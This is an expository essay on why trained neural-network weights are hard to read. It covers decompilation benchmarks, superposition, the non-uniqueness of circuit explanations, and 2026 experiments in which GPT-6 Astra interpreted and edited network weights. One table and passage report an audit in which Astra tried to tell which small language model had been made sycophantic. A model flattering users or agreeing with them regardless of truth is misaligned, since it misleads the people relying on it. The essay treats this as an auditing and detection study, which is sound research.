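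These rates probably understate what the strongest current systems can do, because Kohli and colleagues ran the best method on an open model with 31 billion parameters, and larger models did better in their other tests. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) reports a success rate of up to 88.8% on a different set of programs, which had been deliberately scrambled, after extra training and a step that chooses among several candidate reconstructions. A reconstruction that passes its tests may still not be equivalent to the original program. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so researchers usually compare them on a limited number of inputs.

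Recovering names is harder than recovering behaviour. *REBENCH* (Won, Ma and Jin, 2026) tested seven open models with 13 to 15 billion parameters and gave credit for synonyms. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's suggestions that are right with the share of correct answers it finds. A perfect score is 1. For variable names in unoptimized code for ordinary 64-bit PCs, five of the models scored between 0.10 and 0.21. With optimization, all seven scored below 0.07. Scores for exact types stayed below 0.06 on every kind of processor.

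DIRE's figure of up to 74.3% looks far better, but scores in this field depend heavily on the test. Won and colleagues mention a function-naming tool that scored 0.715 on its developers' own data and less than half that in another team's comparison. They also cite a finding that two developers independently choose the same name for the same function only 6.9% of the time, so a guess can differ from the original name and still be good.

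But a wrong guess can mislead. *LOHRE* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that searches a hash table, a structure in which a program calculates where to store an item from the item itself. An earlier tool based on a language model produced code that was easy to read, but it called the function `tree_find` and named the variables to match, although the program contained no tree.

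Jiang and colleagues reduce such errors by treating each proposed structure as a hypothesis and running the code to test it. If eight bytes in memory might hold either a whole number or the address of something else, their system builds two inputs that differ only in which one the bytes contain. It runs the function on both and compares how far each run gets and how the program uses the value. The system recovered 57.85% of structures correctly on one collection of programs, but only 19.28% when the researchers switched off the test runs and it relied on reading the code alone. On a set of Windows services, the figures were 35.6% and 9.2%.

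### A chip studied as if it were a brain

A researcher who can measure and change everything in a system may still not understand it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles. Engineers had already photographed the chip and built a simulation that reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used this simulation to start up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They already knew how the processor worked, so they could judge whether the methods revealed it.

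"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment that disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each of three games still produced its first picture. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 others stopped two, and 186 stopped one. The transistors in that last group perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need as it started and the others did not. Calling some of them "*Donkey Kong* transistors", as a neuroscientist might, would therefore be misleading.

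Correlations were misleading in a similar way. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the five that the researchers present had no direct role in setting brightness. Another method looks for influence between regions by testing whether past activity in one helps predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which hold values during a calculation, affect the accumulator, where results collect, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When the researchers summarized all the activity in six components, some closely followed the processor's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. So the methods found real variables but did not show how the processor fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction.

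Part of the problem was that the researchers looked for differences between games in the processor, which is the same for every game. The program on the cartridge makes a game *Donkey Kong*. Cummins's distinction applies here, since the processor reads the program as his interpreter reads the chess rules. Someone who wants to know how the game keeps track of its characters would do better to study the values the program stores in memory.

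Jonas and Kording suggest that the disabling experiments would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the processor was running, or had known that processors contain adders and looked for one. They also acknowledge using the methods naively and recording only the first moments of each game. Their results don't show that interventions are useless. Forcing a transistor on shows that something depends on it, but the engineer who overwrites a battery reading with 0.15 has a hypothesis about what the value stands for and can predict exactly what the robot will do next.

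### Is a network like a compiled program?

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks often compare their task to reverse engineering a compiled program, or binary. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, in 2021, described it as "similar to how a programmer might try to reverse engineer complicated binaries". Many researchers now use the term for any study of a model's internals, but the comparison has lasted. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats it and defines the field as translating a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand.

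*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, a 2022 essay by Olah, compares neural networks to compiled programs in detail. The weights correspond to the binary, the network's architecture to the processor that runs the binary, and the activations to the program's memory. Olah argues that nobody can understand a large program or network by trying inputs, because there are far too many. The code is a finite description of what happens for all of them, but a reader can use that description only after dividing the memory into variables that make sense separately. Olah therefore argues that finding the equivalent of variables is arguably the central task in understanding a network.

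If the comparison holds, Cummins's argument also applies to neural networks. The weights would be instructions that the network executes, and the network would not necessarily represent a rule that someone inferred from them. A model, like the chess program with its queen, could reliably behave as if it had a certain goal without constructing that goal in its activations.

How far the comparison helps in practice depends on which of a reverse engineer's footholds a network also offers.

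| Foothold | Compiled program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Exact operations | Every instruction is visible | Every weight and arithmetic step is visible |
| Experiments | A debugger can pause the program and change values | Researchers can record or overwrite any activation |
| Known inputs and outputs | File formats, the screen, the keyboard | For a language model, text in and probabilities out |
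| Separate places for separate values | Usually | Only sometimes |
| Calls to known functions, and readable text | Common | None inside the network |
| Division into tasks | Functions, often with a clear purpose | Layers, which designers do not assign to particular tasks |
| Habits of a programmer | Usually a good guide | No programmer chose the weights |

The first three are at least as good in a network. All the weights are available, and software can change a single activation and rerun the model in moments. But the chip had these advantages too, and they were not enough.

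In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda records a conversation with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software. Yona rarely tries to decompile a whole program. He looks for shortcuts, many of which depend on recognizing something familiar. To find where a program checks its serial number, for example, he would enter a wrong one and wait for the error message. On Windows, a program displays such a message by calling a function with a known name, so he can pause the program there and trace back to the code that made the call. He can also look for a block of code that does a lot of multiplication with fractional numbers. This is unusual in most software, and if the block handles images, it is probably decompressing them. Almost everything in a neural network is multiplication of this kind, so this clue doesn't help there.

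The most serious loss in neural networks is probably separate places for separate values. Olah notes that processors work on whole bytes, which encourages programs to keep the bits of one value together. Functions such as ReLU act on each unit separately, which gives a network some reason to devote single units to single features. Yet many units respond to several unrelated things, partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Nanda calls this part of the comparison a "big disanalogy". Software usually represents its inputs in standard ways that a reverse engineer already knows, whereas finding the representations in a network takes a lot of work.

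Researchers who study decompilers can also check their answers. Kohli's team could report a rate of 58% because it had compiled the programs itself and still had the source code. An ordinary trained network never had source code that set out its algorithm, so someone who claims to have found one of its variables has no original to compare it with. They can only test how well the claim predicts what the network does when its inputs or activations change.

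## Why trained weights cannot be read like source code

Programmers do write source code for a neural network, and most of it is short and clear. It sets out the network's layers and a procedure for finding the weights. The core of a training program for the battery network might look like this:

```
for readings, hours in examples:
    error = (network(readings, weights) - hours) ** 2
    weights = weights - 0.01 * gradient(error, weights)
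```

These lines carry out gradient descent, and a reader can follow every step. But the same lines would train a network to estimate house prices if the examples were descriptions of houses and their prices. What the network learns about batteries or houses comes from the examples and is stored in `weights`, a single variable that can hold billions of numbers.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) noted in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Although researchers could inspect every weight, neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

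Lillicrap and Kording suspected that a trained network has no short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found anything similar for Go, where any short list of rules leaves out a lot that matters. Attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had stalled at about 100,000 numbers, and people still could not read the shrunken networks. Their explanation is that most of the information such a network needs comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns, which nobody could work out from a general principle.

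This explains why there are so many weights, but not why they are unreadable. Nobody can reduce an encyclopedia to a few rules, but a reader can look up balloons without reading the rest. Similarly, a programmer can change one function in a large program while trusting the names of the others to describe what they do. People can also read the weights of very small networks.

### A network small enough to read

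The exclusive-or function, XOR, gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. This network computes it with two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The second unit is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so h₂ computes AND. The first unit counts how many inputs are 1. The output is this count, minus 2 if both inputs are on. In code:

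```
count = x1 + x2
both = x1 and x2
y = count - 2 * both
```

We can now say where the value of `both` is (in the second unit), what it stands for, and what uses it (the output, to cancel the count). If this reading is correct, forcing h₂ to 0 while both inputs are 1 should make the output 2, and it does.

Another network gives the same four answers:

g₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

g₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = g₁ + g₂

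Here g₁ is 1 only when the first input is on and the second is off, and g₂ is 1 only in the opposite case. No unit computes AND. In fact, g₁ and g₂ are both 0 whether both inputs are on or both are off, so no later step could tell those cases apart. Someone who saw only the four answers would not know which network produced them, but the weights settle it at once. (So would an unusual input. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.)

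So weights are not unreadable just because they are numbers. Something must go wrong between two hidden units and many thousands.

### Numbers without names or types

A file of weights usually has some labels, but they give only positions, such as "layer 4, output weights". The name `both` came from working through the arithmetic. A reader could work out what `g0034` means in the robot's program in a similar way, but a unit in the middle of a large network is harder to interpret. It may take in thousands of values and affect thousands more, none with a known meaning. The reader has to start from the inputs or the outputs, where meanings are known, and work inwards through every layer.

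The activations in a layer also all have the same type, so nothing marks one as a charge and another as a place. The next layer adds them up in weighted sums regardless of what they represent. Even the small XOR network subtracts twice a truth value from a count, which would be a type error in many programming languages.

### Reordering and rescaling

The following network looks like a third way to compute XOR:

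u₁ = ReLU(4x₁ + 4x₂ − 4)

u₂ = ReLU(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂)

y = 2u₂ − 0.5u₁

This is the first network with its units in the opposite order and on different scales. For any positive number λ, ReLU(λz) equals λReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 4 and dividing its outgoing weight by 4 leaves the output unchanged. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) call reordering and rescaling the "trivial symmetries" of such networks in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*. A layer with 10 units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and each allows infinitely many choices of scale.

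As a result, a unit's number does not indicate what it computes. A researcher who finds that unit 7 computes AND learns nothing from this about unit 7 in a network that someone else trained on the same data. The size of a single weight also does not show how much it matters, since the 4s in the formula for u₁ play the same role as the 1s in the formula for h₂.

These arbitrary choices of order and scale matter little, though, to someone reading a single network. Programmers can often declare variables in any order too, and `volts` could hold millivolts if every line that used it divided by 1,000. Grillo and Montúfar prove that for any ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer, there is a whole region of possible weights in which the network's function determines every weight, apart from order and scale. The XOR network has nine adjustable numbers,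 counting an additive term of zero in the output, and two of them only set the scale of the two hidden units. But Grillo and Montúfar also construct regions where the weights can change in other ways without changing the function, even though no unit is superfluous.

Parts of a language model can be changed a great deal without affecting its behavior. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. Someone could apply almost any linear transformation to these lists, such as a rotation, and reverse it in the weights that act on them. The model would behave identically, but every number in the lists would be different. A direction in this space can still stand for something, but there is no reason to expect that the 12th number does. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged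 basis if something makes its individual units special, as ReLU does by acting on each one separately. It makes sense to ask what a single unit stands for only in such a layer.

### Features spread over many units

Even in a layer with ReLU, features do not have to line up with units. Suppose a language model tracks whether a text is in French (F) and whether it is about cooking (C), and two units compute, before ReLU,

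a₁ = 0.7F + 0.7C

a₂ = 0.7F − 0.7C

The first unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, in this case French novels and English recipes. Both features are also distributed, because each affects both units. No information is lost, since (a₁ + a₂)/1.4 gives back F exactly, but a researcher who examines the units one at a time will not find a unit for French.

This can happen even when there are enough units for every feature, as here, with two of each. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a rotation like this is enough to make units polysemantic. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), training can also settle on shared units when the task doesn't require them.

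Elhage and colleagues note that many units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image network, respond to one recognizable thing, such as a curve, but that such units seemed rare in large language models. More recent evidence is more favorable to single units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that an account of how a language model produces an answer need not involve more neurons from its ReLU-like layers than features found by sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding directions. This doesn't show that each of those neurons has a single meaning.

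### Three features in two dimensions

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes superposition as a special kind of distributed representation. Storing three features in two dimensions is a simple example.

Give each feature a direction of length 1 in the plane, at 120 degrees to the other two:

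w₁ = (1, 0)

w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The state of the layer is h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃, where each f is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies h by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A direction multiplied by itself in this way gives 1, and by either of the others gives the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5. The reading for the first feature is therefore

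r₁ = f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃

and the other two follow the same pattern. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The negative readings are interference, caused by the overlap between directions. ReLU turns them into 0, leaving 1, 0, 0, which is exactly right. Two numbers have stored three features without error.

The scheme fails when features occur together. If the first two are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after ReLU both read as half their true value. If all three are present, the directions cancel and the layer is in the same state as if none were.

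The usefulness of this arrangement depends on sparsity, or how rarely features occur. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability p. The average squared error of the triangle is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always guess the average for the third, which has an error of p(1 − p). The triangle is better when p is below one third. Its error is about 65 times smaller than the alternative's when features are present 1% of the time, because two of them rarely occur together, but more than twice as large when they are present half the time.

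Elhage and colleagues showed that networks learn such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so higher-dimensional spaces have much more room.

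Superposition is a bigger problem for a reader than the rotation in the French example. There are fewer numbers than features, so no choice of axes gives each feature its own number. If one feature's reading is 0.5, the reader can't tell from that alone whether the feature is weakly present or another feature is interfering.

### What later research confirmed and revised

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. The main idea has held up well. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that large language models show strong superposition. In its toy model, the error caused by overlapping features halves when the number of dimensions doubles, and the language models quantitatively match the toy model's predictions. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody has a list of a real model's true features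 to check it against.

The best-known results of 2022 on this geometry assumed that features occur independently, which makes interference a nuisance that the network should minimize. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Words such as "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, and the networks gave them overlapping directions. The presence of "December" therefore raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually the right guess. The twelve months ended up in a circle, and words with related meanings formed clusters. Researchers had seen such patterns in real language models but could not explain them with polygons. The patterns were strongest when the networks had very little space or when training penalized large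 weights. The angle between two directions may reflect which things occur together in the world, so a reader shouldn't dismiss all overlap as noise.

Whether a layer "contains" a feature also depends partly on how much computation is used to read it out. In the triangle, a more elaborate readout than ReLU can handle pairs. Subtracting the smallest of the raw readings 0.5, 0.5 and −1 from each and dividing by 1.5 gives the correct answer, 1, 1, 0. This works whenever at least one feature is absent. Shi and colleagues organize much of the theory around such differences between readouts. If up to k features can be present at once, a readout that only takes weighted sums needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as k², whereas a method that searches for the sparsest explanation needs roughly k, up to a logarithmic factor.

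A network can also store many more features than it can compute. Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can do simple calculations, such as taking absolute values, while its features are in superposition. *Spectral Superposition* summarizes a later proof by Adler and Shavit that, for a broad class of logical tasks, computing m features in this way takes a number of weights at least proportional to m log m. A network's size therefore limits how many features it can compute, however it shares its units.

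Weights can sometimes be read despite superposition. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) examines the signs of the weights in networks that compute logical expressions. It describes features as having "channels", patterns of signs spread across several units. Channels share units and interfere, so the computation looks inscrutable unit by unit, but the researchers could decipher it from the patterns. However, they knew what kind of expression to look for, which someone reading a language model usually does not.

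### Many explanations for one network

Even when a researcher has dealt with all of this and has an explanation that fits, another may fit too. In the first XOR network, h₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and seemed to be a count. But if we treat any output above 0.5 as "true", h₁ could equally stand for OR, with 1 and 2 both meaning "at least one input is on". The network would then be computing "OR and not AND". Swapping the values 1 and 2 between runs does not rule this out, because the OR reading predicts that neither swap will change whether the output is true. Putting the 2 from the run with both inputs on into the run with only the first on gives an output of 2, which is still true. The opposite swap gives −1, which is still false.

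Here the two readings hardly conflict, because OR is a coarser description of the count. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for conflicts more systematically. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit (every subset of its units and connections that runs from the inputs to the output) and test each one as if it were a complete network.

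One study found 85 circuits in a neural network that computed XOR perfectly. It then interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. The study also worked in reverse, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network that responded to swapped values as the algorithm predicts. It tried only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

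As the researchers increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm fitted rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation. Choosing the simplest one did not solve this problem, and the researchers doubted that anyone should reject an interpretation just because it used one more unit.

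Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, so the 159 places do not represent 159 different algorithms. Their networks also had much more capacity than XOR requires, which leaves room for redundant copies. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' part of the computation.

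### Does the problem persist in language models?

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should produce D. They used a standard algorithm to extract 75 circuits, using common words for some and rarer words for others. Circuits extracted with one group of words generally worked on the others, even though the circuits looked different enough to suggest separate machinery for rare words. In the four larger models, the connections that most groups shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

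To check that their method could detect real differences, the team trained small networks to follow two distinct rules, and the method correctly found separate circuits. Their results confirm that circuits in real language models are not unique, but make this less alarming because much of the variety seems to come from the extraction algorithm, which has to choose among redundant connections, rather than from competing accounts of what the model computes. The team did not examine individual features inside each component, where there could be more disagreement.

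Individual neurons show similar redundancy. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions that require two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to Simba's enemy, Scar. Overwriting 12 selected neurons with their values from the simpler question "Who is the main character?" often changed a model's answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. For the *Lion King* question, between four and eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it alone, so a researcher who stopped after finding one would have missed the other. This happened more often when the model was less sure of its original answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was more confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz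 chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data.

One way around the problem is to test whether two networks work the same way without first identifying how they work. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, vary the parts of a network that don't matter for a task and check whether the resulting family of activations can be told apart from another network's. They tested this on 600 networks built to recognize whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 once. Some networks sorted the list and others looked for duplicates. Their similarity score, from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 between different ways of sorting and 0.01 between sorting and looking for duplicates. So the activations contain evidence about the algorithm, even if the usual criteria for a good explanation don't narrow the candidates to one.

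There is also a theoretical reason to expect the problem to shrink as tasks get harder. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that an easy task has many solutions and a hard one has few. They prove that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task with no more units than they need, and their final layers match up to a linear transformation, then their earlier layers match too, down to single units. XOR is a very easy task, and Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they added more gates, which is consistent with this argument. But the theorems compare two networks, and even identical networks could have many explanations in common. Real networks also seem to have many more units than they need, as the overlapping circuits in the language models suggest.

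The number of explanations also depends on what counts as an explanation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm fits any network perfectly if the translation between the network's states and the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex. In experiments, near-perfect fits appeared even in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, so the fits came from the translation. A natural remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as reading a variable along a direction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* offers some support for this, reporting that as of 2025 nobody had found a variable in a pretrained large language model that required a more complex translation. But researchers have mostly looked for variables that simple translations can find.

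Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different basic quantities and make the same predictions. Williams and colleagues go further and question whether there is one natural way to divide a network into parts. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose. That standard seems right for an engineer who wants to correct a wrong answer about Scar. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a model has a certain goal, if one good explanation includes a state for that goal and an equally good one doesn't.

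### Obstacles of scale and of principle

A network has many weights, and its middle layers are far from the nearest input whose meaning is known. Both problems come from size, and large programs have them too. Faster computers and better tools can help with both. The order and scale of a network's units will always be arbitrary, but this is harmless once a reader knows about it.

Superposition is harder to classify. A network could in principle have a dimension for every feature, but training favours sharing dimensions because there are many features and most are rare. A larger network may just store more features. Superposition is therefore likely to remain in the networks people use, and a reader has to find the directions that represent features before asking what any of them stands for.

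Unlike a stripped program, a trained network never had names for its units, so even in principle there are none to recover.

Practical limits only partly explain why a trained network can have several good explanations, since even a complete record of its weights and of every possible intervention can fit more than one. Source code can be ambiguous too, since `g0034` could stand for a charge or a voltage. But the programmer had already made it a variable, separate from `goal` and `volts`, and readers could argue about what it meant. For a trained network, researchers have to propose the variables as well as their meanings.

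## Experiments in reading weights directly

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a language model could identify what some small networks did by reading their weights. They gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that September, the 17,253 weights of a network as plain numbers, and Astra named the game that the network played. Astra also repaired networks by changing their weights and wrote new ones from scratch. The team called this weight-space programming and predicted that language models would soon optimize weights by reasoning about them.

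Other researchers quickly reproduced the main results but found that Astra's reading of the weights was shallower than those results suggested. In the game networks, Astra relied mostly on the weights next to the inputs, and the prompt had revealed what those inputs meant. In language models, Astra needed to run code, and sometimes the model itself.

### Which game does the network play?

The MIT team's networks had learned Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway by trial and error on a 10-by-10 board. Each network had five inputs for every square, two hidden layers of 32 units, and five outputs for the possible moves. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) lists the inputs as the agent (the player's piece), moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. The prompt labelled these inputs, but Astra could not use tools or run the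 network. It named all four games correctly, with one attempt at each.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test three times for each game. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, each got 12 out of 12. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, both models fell to chance, so they had been using information in how the numbers were arranged.

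Of the network's 17,253 weights, 16,000 are in the first layer and lead directly from a labelled input to a hidden unit. During training, the gradient for such a weight includes the input as a factor, so if the input is always 0, the weight keeps its small initial value. In Breakout, the paddle moves only along the bottom row, so the "agent" weights grow only there. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, turned the first layer into a heatmap with three lines of Python and argued that a person could recognize at least three of the four games from it. The input labels helped Astra the way variable names help someone reading source code.

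Goworek's team then trained networks on three games of its own. In the first, moles pop up in nine holes, and the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" move. Astra found the holes and named Whac-A-Mole in all three attempts. An earlier network with much less training used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six, which it could not have guessed from knowing the game. But Astra wrongly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, and it misread the move that hits moles as one the player avoids.

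In the second game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the layout almost perfectly but never noticed that the ship was doing the shooting, and it called the game Frogger three times. The third game confines the player to the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire shots. In one of three attempts, Astra noted that these moves had strong, specialized weights although the player never left the row. It concluded that they must do something else and suggested shooting, with only 64% confidence. This inference went beyond the layout of the board, but Astra missed the shooting in the other two attempts.

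Astra could usually identify where things were on the board because the labels gave it the content of every input. An auditor would mostly want to know how the network responds to those things, and that also depends on the hidden units, which have no labels.

### Language models and other larger networks

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that the MIT team had presented several quite different techniques as one ability. The table shows what Astra could use in each experiment on trained networks and includes some of the trial numbers from *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026).

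| Task | Weights | Could use Python | Could run the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game | 17,000 | No | No | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a car controller | 172,000 | No | No, but saw one recorded failure | From 0 of 256 to 1,024 of 1,024 runs |
| Find copying heads | 7.2 million | Yes | No | Correct in 3 of 3 models |
| Spot the sycophantic model | 270 million | Yes | No | 0 of 4 |
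| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Yes | Yes, on up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 |
| Improve a model's maths score | 800 million | Yes | Yes, up to 50 passes | From 7.9% to 48.1% |

The first three rows are the only ones in which Astra worked from the raw numbers alone. The shapes were easy for much the same reason as the games. As Maier points out, in a network that draws, the last layer connects hidden units to pixels, so its weights are already close to pictures.

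The repair of the car controller is more impressive. The network had to back a car up before driving it at a jump, and it had never succeeded. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights, about 6,000, in a single reply, and the car then succeeded every time. Astra must have found weights that influence when the car reverses. But with that many changes, it could have overridden the trained behaviour in this situation without understanding how that behaviour worked. The team also tried only one such repair.

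The copying heads are the best evidence here that a language model can find a working part deep inside a trained network. An attention head carries information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, and a copying head makes the model more likely to repeat the text at those earlier positions. Astra examined three small models that process text one character at a time. For each head, it multiplied weight matrices to work out what the head would output for any input. Its list of copying heads exactly matched the team's measurements in all three models. Astra had therefore located the copying heads and worked out what they do without running the models. It used a method published by Elhage and colleagues, which the team had not mentioned in its prompts. Like Yona's tricks for reading binaries, the method works by recognizing a familiar kind of part.

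However, Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from weights alone which of two small language models was sycophantic, meaning prone to flatter users or agree with them. It was right in all three attempts when the researchers let it choose texts and see the models' attention patterns for them, which show how much a model draws on each earlier word. Attention patterns are activations, so this second test went beyond reading weights. Guessing would give three correct answers one time in eight.

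### The edit to Qwen

The most widely discussed result concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On 93% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, the model reached its limit of 32,768 tokens (pieces of text), mostly because it got stuck repeating itself. Astra changed 131,072 of the model's weights, or 0.016%. After the change, 33% of answers reached the limit, and the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

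Astra wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition and compared the model's activations on them to find a direction d that distinguished looping. It then edited two layers to push against this direction. If a layer's units have activations a and the layer normally contributes Wa to the model's running state, the edited layer contributes

Wa − (v·a)d

where v determines how much each unit counts towards the push. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that this is a special case of activation steering, an existing technique for changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. They also note that the prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, found that a standard optimization method could choose v in a couple of runs of about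 a minute each and do the same job with an eighth as many changed weights. Astra's own search had taken about eight hours.

The edit did not make the model better at mathematics. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model scored 44% to 52% in a re-run with its long reasoning mode off, which is the default. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, Astra raised the score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. The MIT team also described the edit as removing an obstacle. Results may vary a lot between attempts, since a single run with 25 forward passes instead of 50 reached only 14.1%.

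The edit shows that pushing against the direction reduces looping, so the direction is related to what causes it. This is evidence about where a state is and what it affects, but it doesn't show that the direction stands for looping. Astra also found the direction by running the model, not by reading its weights.

### Writing a known algorithm into weights

The MIT team also asked Astra to write game-playing networks from the games' rules, without training. Astra's network for a small version of Breakout scored 517 points on average, against 25 for the team's own trained network. This comparison is probably too favorable to Astra, because Goworek and colleagues cite a better-tuned training run that reached 679. The trained networks scored higher on the other two games.

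This ability differs from understanding trained weights, because Astra first designed a program and then chose weights to carry it out, much as someone might choose the weights of the first XOR network so that one unit computes AND. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in its Breakout network are nonzero, and the network uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of these units track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle there. Astra decided in advance where each value would be, what it would stand for and what would use it.

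Other readers can recover the network's design from its weights. Goworek's team gave the weights and the game's rules to Claude Opus 5.5 and a separate session of Astra. Both could analyse the numbers in Python but not run the network, and each wrote a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions the researchers tested. They also succeeded when told nothing about the game. The task resembles decompiling a stripped binary, except that the recovered programs were unusually clean.

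Trained networks look different. One that the team trained on the same game used nearly all its weights, with a median size of 0.08. The median of Astra's non-zero weights was 10, and the largest was 1,000. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) found a pattern similar to Astra's in 21 transformers (the type of network behind language models) that another group had written for language tasks. In those, 99% of the weights were zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. The paper's own written networks did not combine well with training, and a single standard training update removed most of one network's success.

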